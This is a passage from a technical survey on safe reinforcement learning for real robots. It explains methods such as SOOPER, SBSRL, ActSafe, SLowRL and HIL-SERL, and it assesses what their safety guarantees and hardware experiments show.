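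Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, took this step for robots that must hold a position, such as an upright pendulum. They start with a simple physical model and use a Gaussian process to learn its errors. Safety depends on a **Lyapunov function** $v(x)$, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If every step from every state where $v(x)$ is below a certain value reduces $v(x)$, the robot can never leave that set of states.

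Because the model is uncertain, the algorithm demands that even a pessimistic prediction of the next height is lower than the current one:

$$v(\mu(x,u))+L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u)\;<\;v(x)-L_{\Delta v}\,\tau.$$

Here $u$ is the action in state $x$, and $L_v$ limits how steep the bowl is. A computer can only check a grid of states, so the last term covers the states in between and is proportional to the grid spacing $\tau$. The algorithm finds the largest height for which every grid state below it satisfies the condition. The states below that height form the safe region. The algorithm then takes a measurement where the model is most uncertain, choosing only among actions that are sure to keep the robot inside this region. Each measurement can enlarge the region and allow a better policy.

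The test used a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to stop it from falling once it tilted past a certain angle. The initial model had too small a mass and no friction. Using 50 measurements, the algorithm enlarged the safe region and improved a small neural-network policy, and the pendulum never fell.

The grid is the main obstacle to using this method on robots with more joints. With 100 values per variable, a grid over a pendulum's angle and speed has 10,000 states, while one over a quadruped's twelve joint angles and twelve joint speeds has $10^{48}$. Wendl and colleagues add that the method relies on a manual reset at every time step.

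As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, remove the grid by judging whole episodes instead of single states. After $n$ episodes, the set of plausible models $\mathcal{F}_n$ contains every model that stays within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the current prediction $\mu_n$. A policy is acceptable if its expected cost is within the budget under the worst of them:

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi,f)\;\le\;d.$$

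For a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe ignores the task and chooses the acceptable policies about which the model is most uncertain. It then starts to maximise the reward. The early exploration can gather data that a learner seeking only reward would miss. Suppose a car can reach its goal by a long way round some tyres or through a narrow gap between them, and only the long way is acceptable at first. A learner seeking only reward would keep refining the long way and collect no data on tight turns, so the gap would never become acceptable.

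ActSafe comes with a proof that, with high probability, every episode stays within the budget and the final policy is close to the best one reachable. The proof requires a very large number of exploratory episodes because that number grows with at least the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64.

All the experiments were simulations. With Gaussian processes, ActSafe never broke the safety constraints while learning to control a pendulum and a pole on a cart, whereas a version that trusted the model's average prediction did. Avoiding violations lowered ActSafe's final reward. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks and allowed 200,000 steps of data collection before applying the safety constraints. This is a small fraction of the simulated training, but on a robot that makes 50 decisions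 a second it would mean more than an hour without protection.

### SOOPER: falling back on a cautious policy

SOOPER (Wendl et al., ICLR 2026) avoids this unprotected start by using a prior policy that can already do the task, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. In most of the simulated experiments, the prior policy came from SPiDR. While the robot learns, a second policy explores, and the prior policy takes over whenever further exploration could exceed the budget.

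#### The handover rule

Before each action, SOOPER predicts what would happen if the robot carried it out and then followed the prior policy for the rest of the episode. It adds a penalty wherever the model is unsure:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right].$$

The first part is the predicted cost $c$, and the second is the model's uncertainty $\sigma_n$ multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The penalty saves the algorithm from searching for the worst plausible model at every step, because with a large enough $\lambda$ the sum is at least as high as the cost under that model. The exploring policy keeps control at step $t$ as long as

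$$\underbrace{c_{<t}}_{\text{cost so far}}+\;\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)\;<\;d.$$

This example uses a budget $d$ of 10 and omits the discount factor. The table shows the same moment in an early episode and in a later one, when the model has seen more data.

| | Cost so far | Predicted cost | Uncertainty penalty | Total | Policy in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early episode | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 | Prior policy |
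| Later episode | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 9.5 | Exploring policy |

The action is no safer in the later episode, but the model's uncertainty has fallen enough for the robot to allow it. The early total of 11 is for an action that the robot rejects, so it does not mean that the robot has already gone too far. One step earlier, the plan to switch to the prior policy still passed the check. A predictive safety filter's backup plan stays valid for the same reason.

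A robot that has used little of its budget can explore more freely than one that has already hit something. It can also enter states that the prior policy would avoid, if the prior policy could still finish from there within the budget.

#### Simulated episodes that end at the handover

The exploring policy trains inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. Whenever the rule would hand control to the prior policy, the simulated episode ends and the exploring policy receives a final reward, a pessimistic estimate of the total reward the prior policy would collect from then on.

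Suppose the prior policy would earn another 20 points from that moment. If the exploring policy can earn 35 by a route that stays within the budget, ending the episode loses it 15 points, so it learns to avoid the handover. If its best alternative earns 15, it learns to hand over. The budget is no longer a separate constraint in training, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the problem without the changing penalty of a Lagrangian method.

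In simulated tests, the number of handovers fell during training. When Wendl and colleagues let simulated episodes continue past the handover, the policy kept proposing unsafe behaviour because its training included no signal that the prior policy would take over.

The training reward also includes a bonus for visiting states where the model's predictions are uncertain, so the car in the earlier example can collect data on tight turns while it learns the task, without ActSafe's separate exploration phase. The bonus has to be large enough for the safe set to grow sufficiently, but not so large that the car wastes episodes on states that do not matter for the task.

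A prior policy that can do the task also helps. In one simulated test, the goal was half as wide as the one the prior policy had trained on. A handwritten backup that only braked kept the robot within its budget, but learning was slower than with SOOPER. Policies that started from scratch did not learn the task in 200 episodes.

#### The two theorems

SOOPER's safety theorem states that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The other theorem is about **regret**, the total reward lost during learning compared with always using the best safe policy. If that policy earns 100 points per episode and the robot earns 60, 80 and 90 in its first three episodes, the regret is 70.

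The regret after $N$ episodes grows no faster than $\sqrt{N}$, apart from a factor that reflects how complicated the robot's dynamics are. This factor grows slowly for simple dynamics, so running 100 times as many episodes raises the total loss roughly tenfold and reduces the average loss per episode to about a tenth. ActSafe's proof covers only the final policy and doesn't limit how poorly earlier policies perform.

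### SBSRL: checking every sampled model

SOOPER's penalty can be more cautious than necessary, and its exploration bonus needs tuning. Vignola and colleagues address both in SBSRL, which they published in May 2026. Instead of adding a penalty to one prediction, SBSRL draws $M$ complete models of the robot from those that the prior knowledge allows. A policy may run only if it meets the budget in all of them, with a small margin $\Delta$:

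$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\;\le\;d-\Delta\qquad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M.$$

Suppose the budget is 10 and the margin is negligible. Five models predict that a fast policy will have a cost of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 12. The average is 6.8, so a method that checks only the average would run the policy. SBSRL rejects it because the fifth prediction exceeds the budget. If new data later correct that prediction to 8, SBSRL allows the policy.

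This protects the robot if at least one sampled model is close to the truth. The proof calculates how many samples make that likely:

$$M\;\ge\;\frac{\log\delta}{\log\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure, $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits how far the truth can be from the initial model, and $\phi$ grows as the closeness requirement becomes stricter. With $\delta=0.05$, $B=2$ and $\phi=1$, the required number of models is 59 for one state variable, about 1,200 for two and about 4 billion for seven. Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their simulations with Gaussian processes and found that far fewer than the theoretical number were enough in practice.

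SBSRL also makes exploration a constraint by requiring each policy to encounter at least a set amount of model uncertainty in total over an episode. If the policy with the highest reward falls short of that amount, the algorithm has to choose a more informative one. When no safe policy can meet the requirement, the robot has little left to learn within the safe set, and exploration ends.

On a simulated pendulum, SBSRL reached good performance sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration. The user still has to choose how much uncertainty to require, and if the amount is too high, the constraint switches off early and the robot explores too little. A bad choice affects how well the robot learns but, at least in theory, not its safety.

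### Safe behaviour that stays out of reach

A robot may never find the best safe policy, even with unlimited data. Suppose a car can safely pass an obstacle on either side. The right side is faster, but the prior policy goes left. Shifting that policy gradually to the right would drive the car into the obstacle, so no series of small, safe changes leads to the faster route.

All the methods in this section depend on such a series, because their proofs extend safety from an already accepted policy to others that differ only slightly. SafeOpt guarantees only the best gains that it can reach safely from its starting point. Vignola and colleagues call a policy reachable if a continuous path of safe policies connects it to the prior ones, and their theorem guarantees a result close to the best reachable policy. A larger safety margin can make some safe policies unreachable, because it may remove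 a narrow bridge that is the only connection between two safe regions.

A model of the robot's motion can sometimes extend learning from one safe region to the other. If the car handles the same way on both sides of the obstacle, data from the left may make the model confident enough for the algorithm to accept the route on the right directly. The theorems don't guarantee this, and it won't happen if, for example, the floor is different on the right. Engineers can also supply a second prior policy that goes right, so learning starts in both regions.

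### The race-car experiments

SOOPER and SBSRL both learned on a real remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and the policy chose an action 60 times a second. A motion-capture system measured the car's position, and delays in the measurements and motors made the car harder to control. As in the SPiDR tests, the cost of a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy.

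SOOPER's prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Wendl and colleagues ran the training with five random seeds. By the end, the car earned about twice the reward it had with the prior policy, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout. They also repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained offline on 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes of driving. The car again improved and stayed within its budget.

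For SBSRL, Vignola and colleagues also recorded 25,000 steps with a safe but slow policy and trained their initial model on them. The car then practised for 75 episodes in each of three runs. To compensate for the delays, each observation contained the last five measurements and commands, a total of 45 numbers. They compared SBSRL with a version that started from the same data but applied the budget only to its models' average prediction. SBSRL earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within its budget of 15, while the averaging version had higher costs during training.

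The comparison is good evidence that accounting for the models' disagreement prevents collisions, because the two versions differed in nothing else. But three runs are few, and both papers report the cost averaged over runs, so one run could exceed the budget even if the average did not. "Safe" is also used loosely here, since the budget of 15 allows light contact with the tyres. Neither paper tested a real legged robot or arm, where a small error can cause a fall or break an object.

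In five simulated tasks, SBSRL achieved higher reward than SOOPER over 25 runs per task and kept its safety cost within the budget. No experiment compared the two methods on the real car.

### How far the guarantees apply

The proofs for all these methods assume that the model is **calibrated**, which means that the truth lies within its error bounds for every state and action and in every episode. For a Gaussian process, this follows from a limit on how large and how irregular the unknown function can be. The limit is a single number $B$, called a norm bound, and it feeds into the width of the error bounds. In SBSRL, for example,

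$$\beta_n=B+\sqrt{2\big(\gamma+1+\ln(d_x/\delta)\big)},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much the data collected so far could reveal about the dynamics.

Engineers have to choose $B$ before the robot moves, and several papers question whether they can. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found no practically relevant example of an engineer deriving a value from realistic prior knowledge. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that too high a value makes the robot overly cautious, while too low a value may let it explore unsafely. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports significant safety violations in numerical tests when the value was too low. It also objects that many practical versions of SafeOpt replace the calculated $\beta$ with a rule of thumb, which invalidates the guarantee. The drone's $\beta=2$ was also a rule of thumb.

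Researchers disagree about the remedy. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes an algorithm, LoSBO, that needs only a bound on the measurement noise and a **Lipschitz constant**, which limits how fast the score can change as the gains change. Engineers can at least interpret this constant. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that Lipschitz constants are about as hard to estimate as $B$, and proposes estimating $B$ from data instead, deliberately on the high side. Any such estimate still assumes that the function is not much rougher where the robot has never been. SOOPER's proof needs both a norm bound and Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the reward and the cost.

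The versions that ran on the race car do not use Gaussian processes, because their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. They use an **ensemble**, a group of neural networks trained on the same data, and treat disagreement among the networks as uncertainty. If all the networks make the same mistake, they agree and the robot proceeds. SPiDR has the same weakness with its simulators. Vignola and colleagues call their ensemble version, which used five networks, an "empirical heuristic" not covered by the theorems.

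SOOPER's penalty weight $\lambda$ has a similar problem. The safety theorem specifies

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor, $\bar C$ depends on the largest possible cost and $\sigma$ is the level of random noise. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the race car's seven state variables, the factors $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and $1+\sqrt{d_x}$ alone multiply to about 360. A penalty that large could make the prior policy take over almost all the time. In simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues varied the weight as a setting and found that higher values kept the cost within the budget more consistently, while lower ones earned more reward.

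The simulated results suggest that the ensemble versions can tolerate some error. SOOPER stayed within its budget when random disturbances changed every action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although its prior policies had trained without disturbances. These tests cover only particular kinds of error, and an owner cannot know in advance whether a real robot's errors will be of the same kind.

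Even if every assumption holds, the theorems limit only the expected cost, and tracking the cost during an episode does not change this. In the later episode of the SOOPER example, the predicted cost of 3 could be the average of a cost of 30 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the others. The handover rule would still allow the action, although the total would reach 36 in that one episode, against a budget of 10. Both research groups name limits on individual states as future work.

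The methods also need a safe way to begin each episode. A car can drive back to its starting point or someone can carry it there, and SBSRL's three runs required 225 such resets. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that manual resets are hard to arrange in practice. Learning without them remains an open problem for both methods, because their guarantees only cover episodes that begin in a familiar range of starting states. The guarantees don't cover a robot that has to continue from wherever its last attempt ended.

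## Restricting how much of the policy can change

SOOPER and SBSRL limit a robot to behaviour that a learned model of its motion predicts to be safe. Engineers can also limit the robot without such a prediction, by letting training change only a small part of the policy's behaviour or change that behaviour only slightly.

Restricting how much of the policy can change can prevent accidents by shortening the practice. An algorithm improves a policy by comparing noisy trials, and the more numbers it adjusts at once, the harder it is to tell which of them made a trial go well. *SPAARS* (Swaminathan and Hazra, 2026) calculates the effect for a policy that explores by adding equally strong noise to each output. Cutting the number of outputs from $d$ to $k$ multiplies the variance of the estimated update by at most $k/d$, provided the ratings of the tried actions vary no more than before. A quadruped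 that explores with three numbers instead of twelve joint targets would then need roughly a quarter as many trials for an equally accurate update.

Individual trials may also be safer, because the robot stays closer to behaviour it has already shown. However, the best policy may lie outside the permitted changes, in which case further training cannot reach it.

### Action limits that widen as the robot improves

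A quadruped whose joints can move only slightly from a standing pose rarely falls, but it can't walk fast either. Smith, Cao and Levine (2023), in *Grow Your Limits*, therefore widened the permitted range during learning. Their policy chooses a target angle for each of a Unitree Go1's twelve joints, and training subtracts a penalty from the critic's rating of each action:

$$10\sum_{i}\max\big(0,\;|a_i|-\epsilon\big).$$

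Here $a_i$ is the scaled target for joint $i$, and $\epsilon$ is the current range. With a range of 0.3, a target of 0.5 for one joint incurs a penalty of 2 points. The range grows by a fixed amount at every step. A second network learns to predict the robot's next state, and whenever its error exceeds a threshold, the range shrinks by a tenth before it starts to grow again. When a robot walks off a hard floor onto a mattress, the penalty therefore pushes it back towards smaller movements.

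The Go1 learned to walk from scratch on flat ground, reaching 0.62 metres per second in about 80 minutes, compared with 0.44 under fixed limits. Without any limits, its movements were too violent for the researchers to collect even a small amount of data. They compared falls during training only in simulation, where a range that grew regardless of the prediction errors led to many more falls. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not a proper safety mechanism and that this could matter more for larger robots.

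Daneshmand and colleagues object that such limits work only if the robot is stable when it hardly moves. A Go1 meets this condition, but a two-legged robot has to balance constantly, and limiting its movements may prevent the large step it needs to avoid falling.

### A small correction to a frozen policy

If a robot already has a useful policy, engineers can freeze it and train a second policy that only adds a correction, called a **residual**:

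$$a=a_{\text{base}}+a_{\text{res}},\qquad \|a_{\text{res}}\|\le\epsilon.$$

*Res-HIL* (2026) traces residual reinforcement learning to Johannink and colleagues, who used it to learn corrections to a conventional controller on real assembly tasks. Later work applied the method to policies trained on demonstrations. In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025), a humanoid with five-fingered hands learned its corrections entirely in the real world.

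Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, trained corrections to a policy's commands on a TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with two arms. Commands ranged from −1 to 1, and the correction could be at most 0.3. The robot practised putting bread on a plate, sweeping up litter and carrying bread between tables, while an operator took over when failure was imminent. Average success rose from 39% to 75% after 25 to 40 minutes of practice per task. Most of the improvement came from training separate corrections for the wheels and the arms. A single correction for both reached only 42.5% in the same time, so a tight bound does not by itself make learning fast.

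Gong and colleagues explain that too small a bound leaves the original policy's mistakes uncorrected, while too large a bound makes learning unstable. The bound limits the correction to each command, but not the total change. If a full command moves the gripper 2 centimetres, a correction of 0.3 adds 6 millimetres. At ten commands a second, corrections in the same direction could shift the gripper 6 centimetres in one second, unless the original policy counteracts them. That is far enough to hit a glass that the original policy would have missed.

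*When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) also restricts when the correction acts and in which directions. A person first corrects a humanoid's arm during eight to ten attempts per task. From recordings of these attempts, a classifier learns to recognise the moments just before a person would step in, and a statistical analysis finds the two or three combinations of joint movements that account for at least 96% of the squared size of the corrections. The robot then explores only along those combinations, and only when the classifier switches the correction on. At all other times, it carries out the original action unchanged.

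During exploration, the correction was active 8.5% of the time when the arm was inserting a marker into a groove and 21.3% when it was stacking cups. Average success over three tasks rose from 33% to 75%, with twelve test attempts per task. However, in held-out recordings of the marker task, the classifier recognised only 17 of the 36 moments at which a person started to correct the robot. Missing one of these moments adds no exploration risk, but the original mistake goes uncorrected.

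### Exploring among familiar actions

Exploration can also be confined to actions that resemble the demonstrations. SCORE does this in simulation by choosing the input to a frozen policy that would normally be random. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, learn to choose this input on real arms. After about 40 practice episodes, a Franka arm's success at putting a cube in a bowl rose from 2 of 10 attempts to 9 of 10. A standard algorithm that learned in the ordinary action space scored 0 of 10 after the same amount of practice, even when a person intervened to help. These tests did not count collisions.

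SPAARS builds the space of familiar actions separately. A network learns to compress each demonstrated action into a shorter list of numbers $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ and the current state back into an action. The robot explores by varying $z$. Because compression loses detail, the decoder cannot reproduce every action exactly, and Swaminathan and Hazra prove a limit on the resulting loss of reward:

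$$J_{\text{any}}-J_{\text{decoder}}\;\le\;\frac{L\,e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the difference in expected total reward between the best policy that can use any action and the best one that works through the decoder. On the right, $e$ is the decoder's typical error, $L$ limits how sharply future reward changes with the action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With an error of 0.01, an $L$ of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is at most 5 points. The proof assumes that the demonstrations cover the situations and actions of a near-optimal policy, and the loss can be larger if they do not.

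To recover this loss, SPAARS trains a second policy that controls the robot directly. It starts by imitating the decoder's actions. In one version, it takes control only where the critics' value estimates are clearly higher for its action than for the decoder's and roughly match one another. The robot regains precision, but its actions can leave the restricted space, and the critics' estimates are then its only protection.

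Swaminathan and Hazra describe exploration through the decoder as safe by construction if the demonstrations are safe. Even then, an action that was harmless in the demonstrations may be dangerous in a situation they did not include. All the experiments were simulated, and none counted failures. In a simulated kitchen, SPAARS scored 0.825 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for an earlier method, and reached the earlier method's final score in a fifth of the steps. The researchers attribute that speed entirely to starting from a pretrained policy, so it is weak evidence of any benefit from a smaller space. In a version that hands over control gradually, a simulated hopping robot's score dipped during the handover, and a real robot might have fallen at that point.

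### Low-rank updates

The policy's weights can be restricted instead of its actions. **Low-rank adaptation**, or LoRA, is a technique from language models that freezes a layer's weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$h=W_0x+BAx.$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input and $h$ is its output before the activation function. The **rank** is the number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, full training adjusts 65,536 weights, while a rank-1 update adjusts 512.

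For a layer with three inputs and two outputs, a rank-1 update could be

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad BA=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&-0.2&0.4\\0.1&-0.1&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ reduces the input to a single number, and $B$ scales that number to give the change in each output. For the input $(1,1,1)$, the number is $1-1+2=2$, so the outputs change by 0.4 and 0.2. For $(1,1,0)$, the number is zero, so the outputs don't change. The first output always changes by twice as much as the second, so this update cannot raise one while lowering the other.

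Low rank limits the direction of the change but not its size. Multiplying $B$ by 100 makes the change 100 times larger and leaves its rank at one. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how far a policy can drift that depends on the rank, but for language models and in a simplified setting with one layer. Nobody can calculate a robot's chance of falling from the rank of its update.

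### SLowRL

SLowRL, by Daneshmand and colleagues, combines low-rank updates with a recovery policy. It freezes a policy trained in simulation and adds the product $BA$ of two small matrices to the weights of every layer, which cuts the number of trainable weights by about 99%. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so $BA=0$ and the robot's average action is initially unchanged. (If both started at zero, neither would change during training, because the update to each matrix is proportional to the other.) PPO then trains $A$ and $B$.

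The recovery policy takes over when the robot nears the edge of a manually defined safe region, for example because its trunk pitches or rolls too far. It learned in simulation, with varied masses, friction and pushes, to return the robot from many states to a steady upright pose. It does not depend on the task, so trotting and jumping can share it.

#### Fewer failures, with gaps in the evidence

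Daneshmand and colleagues compared SLowRL with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. The table gives the number of failures during training, such as falls, averaged over four runs.

| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning without the recovery policy | 14.25 | 69 |
| Full fine-tuning with the recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0 | 2 |

The recovery policy alone prevented about half of the trotting failures and three-quarters of the jumping failures. Adding low-rank updates prevented most of the rest. Low-rank updates were not tested without the recovery policy, so the table does not support the suggestion that the low rank acts as a safety filter on its own.

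The jumping figures are also inconsistent. In the text, Daneshmand and colleagues give 27 failures instead of 17.5 for full fine-tuning with the recovery policy, none instead of 2 for SLowRL, and a placeholder "x" instead of 69. SLowRL does better on either set of figures, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

The paper does not state whether the failures happened in simulation or on the robot. Simulation is more likely, because the table includes trotting, for which the paper shows no hardware results, and the failure counts come up in the discussion of the simulated learning curves. The researchers also made the initial policy deliberately fragile. This is a demanding test of an update method, but a sturdier policy might fall far less often during full fine-tuning.

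Movements also became smoother with SLowRL. The average change between consecutive actions fell by 89% during trotting practice, compared with 39% for full fine-tuning. For jumping, it fell by 36% with SLowRL and 6% with full fine-tuning.

#### Learning time and rank

To measure learning speed, Daneshmand and colleagues trained policies in one simulator and refined them in another with different contact physics, running in real time. SLowRL regained the original reward in 38% less time for trotting and 55% less for jumping. (One sentence in the paper has the time falling *to* 38% and 55%, but the headline reduction of 46.5% is the average of the two numbers, which fits only the first reading.)

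Rank 1 worked best, regaining the original reward in 75 minutes. Ranks 2, 4 and 8 learned more slowly and had not overtaken it after 230 minutes. All ranks used the same settings, so a different learning rate might have helped the higher ones.

#### Why the critic has to adapt too

When Daneshmand and colleagues adapted the policy but froze the critic, training failed to produce a good gait. The critic's final error was 0.2, compared with 0.007 when the critic was adapted too. PPO evaluates an action partly by the value the critic assigns to the states that follow, so an outdated critic can push even a restricted policy in the wrong direction. For example, if a steep landing was worth 10 in the first simulator but only 4 in the second, a frozen critic still assigns it 10, and PPO keeps steering the policy towards steep landings.

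#### The hardware test

On a real Go2, SLowRL raised the average reward for jumping from −19 to −7 in 60 minutes, while full fine-tuning with the recovery policy levelled off near −15. SLowRL also brought the timing of the robot's foot contacts 9% closer to the intended pattern. This is good evidence that a very small update can correct for the gap between simulation and a real robot, and do so faster than a full update.

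However, it is the only learning curve from hardware, and it covers one task on flat ground, with a motion-capture system supplying the robot's exact position and velocity. A robot outdoors would have to estimate both from its own sensors. Daneshmand and colleagues do not report how many times the robot fell in this test or how often the recovery policy took over, so the claim of near-zero failures depends on the results in the table.

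### When a small change is not enough

SLowRL's success suggests that its simulated policy was nearly right and needed much the same adjustment everywhere. New terrain may require several unrelated adjustments. Suppose a layer has to raise its first output when the robot's feet slip and its second when they meet a step:

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This change has rank 2. The best rank-1 approximation makes one of the adjustments and omits the other, or compromises between them. A network with many layers has more freedom, but the problem remains. Daneshmand and colleagues expect that stairs or debris may need a higher rank. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a low rank keeps only the most essential part of a change and a higher rank can capture more complex changes.

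The failures of bounded corrections are easier to see. When the TIAGo++ carried bread between tables, stopping slightly out of place could leave the bread out of its arm's reach, and its wheels sometimes stuck after long use. A correction of 0.3 could not fix either problem, and the success rate on this task reached only 40%.

Varying a policy's random input rarely corrects a mistake that almost every input produces. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) describe general-purpose policies that keep reaching for the wrong object in this way, although they can grasp the right one. They instead nudge the policy's internal calculation towards a target that a person or another model points out, which raised the score of a real Franka arm from 32% to 79%. They also prove that this kind of steering cannot produce a motion to which the policy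 gives zero probability, so an arm that has only learned to lift could not be steered into unscrewing a lid.

In such cases, engineers can add demonstrations, retrain in simulation, or loosen the restriction and accept riskier exploration. These cases are hard to identify in advance. Wagenmaker and colleagues say their method offers no clear way to predict how much a given policy can improve, so a laboratory may discover that the restriction is too tight only after the robot has practised for an hour without getting better.

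## People, resets and physical limits around the learning robot

Restricting what training can change does not stop a robot from hitting things. In *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a robot learned to place beads by varying only the random input of a frozen policy, but it still made unintended contact with the table. The learned inputs had drifted towards the edge of their permitted range, where the critics' estimates were high but differed from one another. The researchers then switched to a different learning rule. Most training runs on real robots therefore also limit the robot's position, speed and force and have a person watch, since these protections work whatever the algorithm does.

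### Limits on position, speed and force

| Protection | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace box | The gripper leaving a set region | Collisions inside the box, or by the elbow or a held object |
| Speed limit | Hard impacts | Slow crushing |
| Compliant control | Large forces when the arm pushes against something | Damage to parts that break under small forces |
| Padding | Some of the damage from falls and bumps | Worn gears, overheated motors |
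| Gantry | Falls to the floor | Legs striking each other |
| Emergency stop | Further powered movement | Anything that happens before someone presses it |

A workspace box can be very small. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to insert a USB plug. Its gripper could move at most 3 centimetres sideways, 16 centimetres down and 1 centimetre up from its starting point, and at most 1 centimetre per action. The box had to include the socket, which was about 15 centimetres away, so the arm could still ram the plug into the socket's edge.

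Compliant control limits the force of such contacts. The arm behaves as if a spring connected it to the position that the policy commands:

$$F=k\,(x_{\text{ref}}-x)-b\,\dot x,\qquad |x_{\text{ref}}-x|\le\Delta.$$

Here $x$ is the gripper's position, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the commanded position, $k$ is the spring stiffness and $b$ is the damping coefficient. The controller never lets the commanded position get more than $\Delta$ ahead of the real one. Suppose the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and the policy commands a point 10 centimetres below a tabletop. Without the limit, the arm would press down with 100 newtons. With $\Delta$ set to 1 centimetre, it presses with 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. That force won't damage a table but could bend a connector's pins.

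For legged robots the main hazard is falling, so laboratories use foam mats, padded shells or a gantry (a frame with a rope that catches the robot). If the rope is too tight, it carries some of the robot's weight, and the policy may learn to depend on support it won't have later. *Robot Trains Robot* uses a second robot to protect a humanoid and reset it. An emergency stop is less useful for a legged robot than for an arm on a table, because the legged robot can collapse when it loses power.

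### How quickly a person can react

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long an operator takes to stop a failing robot. In its recordings of a real arm, failed attempts ended about two seconds after the failure began. At 250 millimetres per second, a common speed limit for work near people, a gripper travels half a metre in that time. Some of the delay may have been deliberate, since an operator might wait to see whether the robot recovers. But even with a half-second reaction time, the gripper would travel more than 12 centimetres.

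Stopping early protects the robot, but it also leaves less data for training an automatic failure detector to replace the operator. Only 9–14% of the frames in the failed real attempts came after the failure began, compared with about 65% in simulated attempts that ran to their time limit. A detector trained on the real recordings scored 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on equally few simulated attempts had median scores between 0.86 and 1.00. The researchers attribute the difference to how much of each failure the recordings contain.

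### HIL-SERL: learning from takeovers

A supervisor who takes control of the robot can also teach it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system built around this idea. Several 2026 systems extend HIL-SERL or are compared with it.

An operator spends about five minutes steering the arm with a hand controller to collect examples of success and failure. A classifier trained on these images supplies the reward, which is positive only when the task is complete. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that, the robot practises by itself, and the operator can briefly take over at any step with a SpaceMouse, a kind of three-dimensional joystick.

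The system keeps two stores of data. Demonstrations go into the first, the policy's own steps go into the second, and the operator's corrections go into both. Every training batch draws half its steps from each store. If the first store holds 3,000 steps and the second holds 60,000, the algorithm uses a step from the first 20 times as often as a step from the second, so a few seconds of correction can have a large effect.

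HIL-SERL does not simply copy the operator. Its off-policy critic learns what the corrections led to, and the policy can then find something better. An older method, HG-DAgger, trains the policy to imitate the corrections. Luo and colleagues gave HG-DAgger the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of takeovers, and tested most policies 100 times:

| Task | Training time | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, HG-DAgger | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
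|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

As with RL-100, a perfect test score leaves room for occasional failures, here in up to about 3% of attempts.

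The corrections were essential for the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the same system succeeded in 48% of attempts at the memory card task and in none at the dashboard task. The researchers used no live corrections for two fast tasks, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Corrections would have been impractical there, so human takeover offers the least protection when the robot moves fastest.

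#### The falling takeover rate

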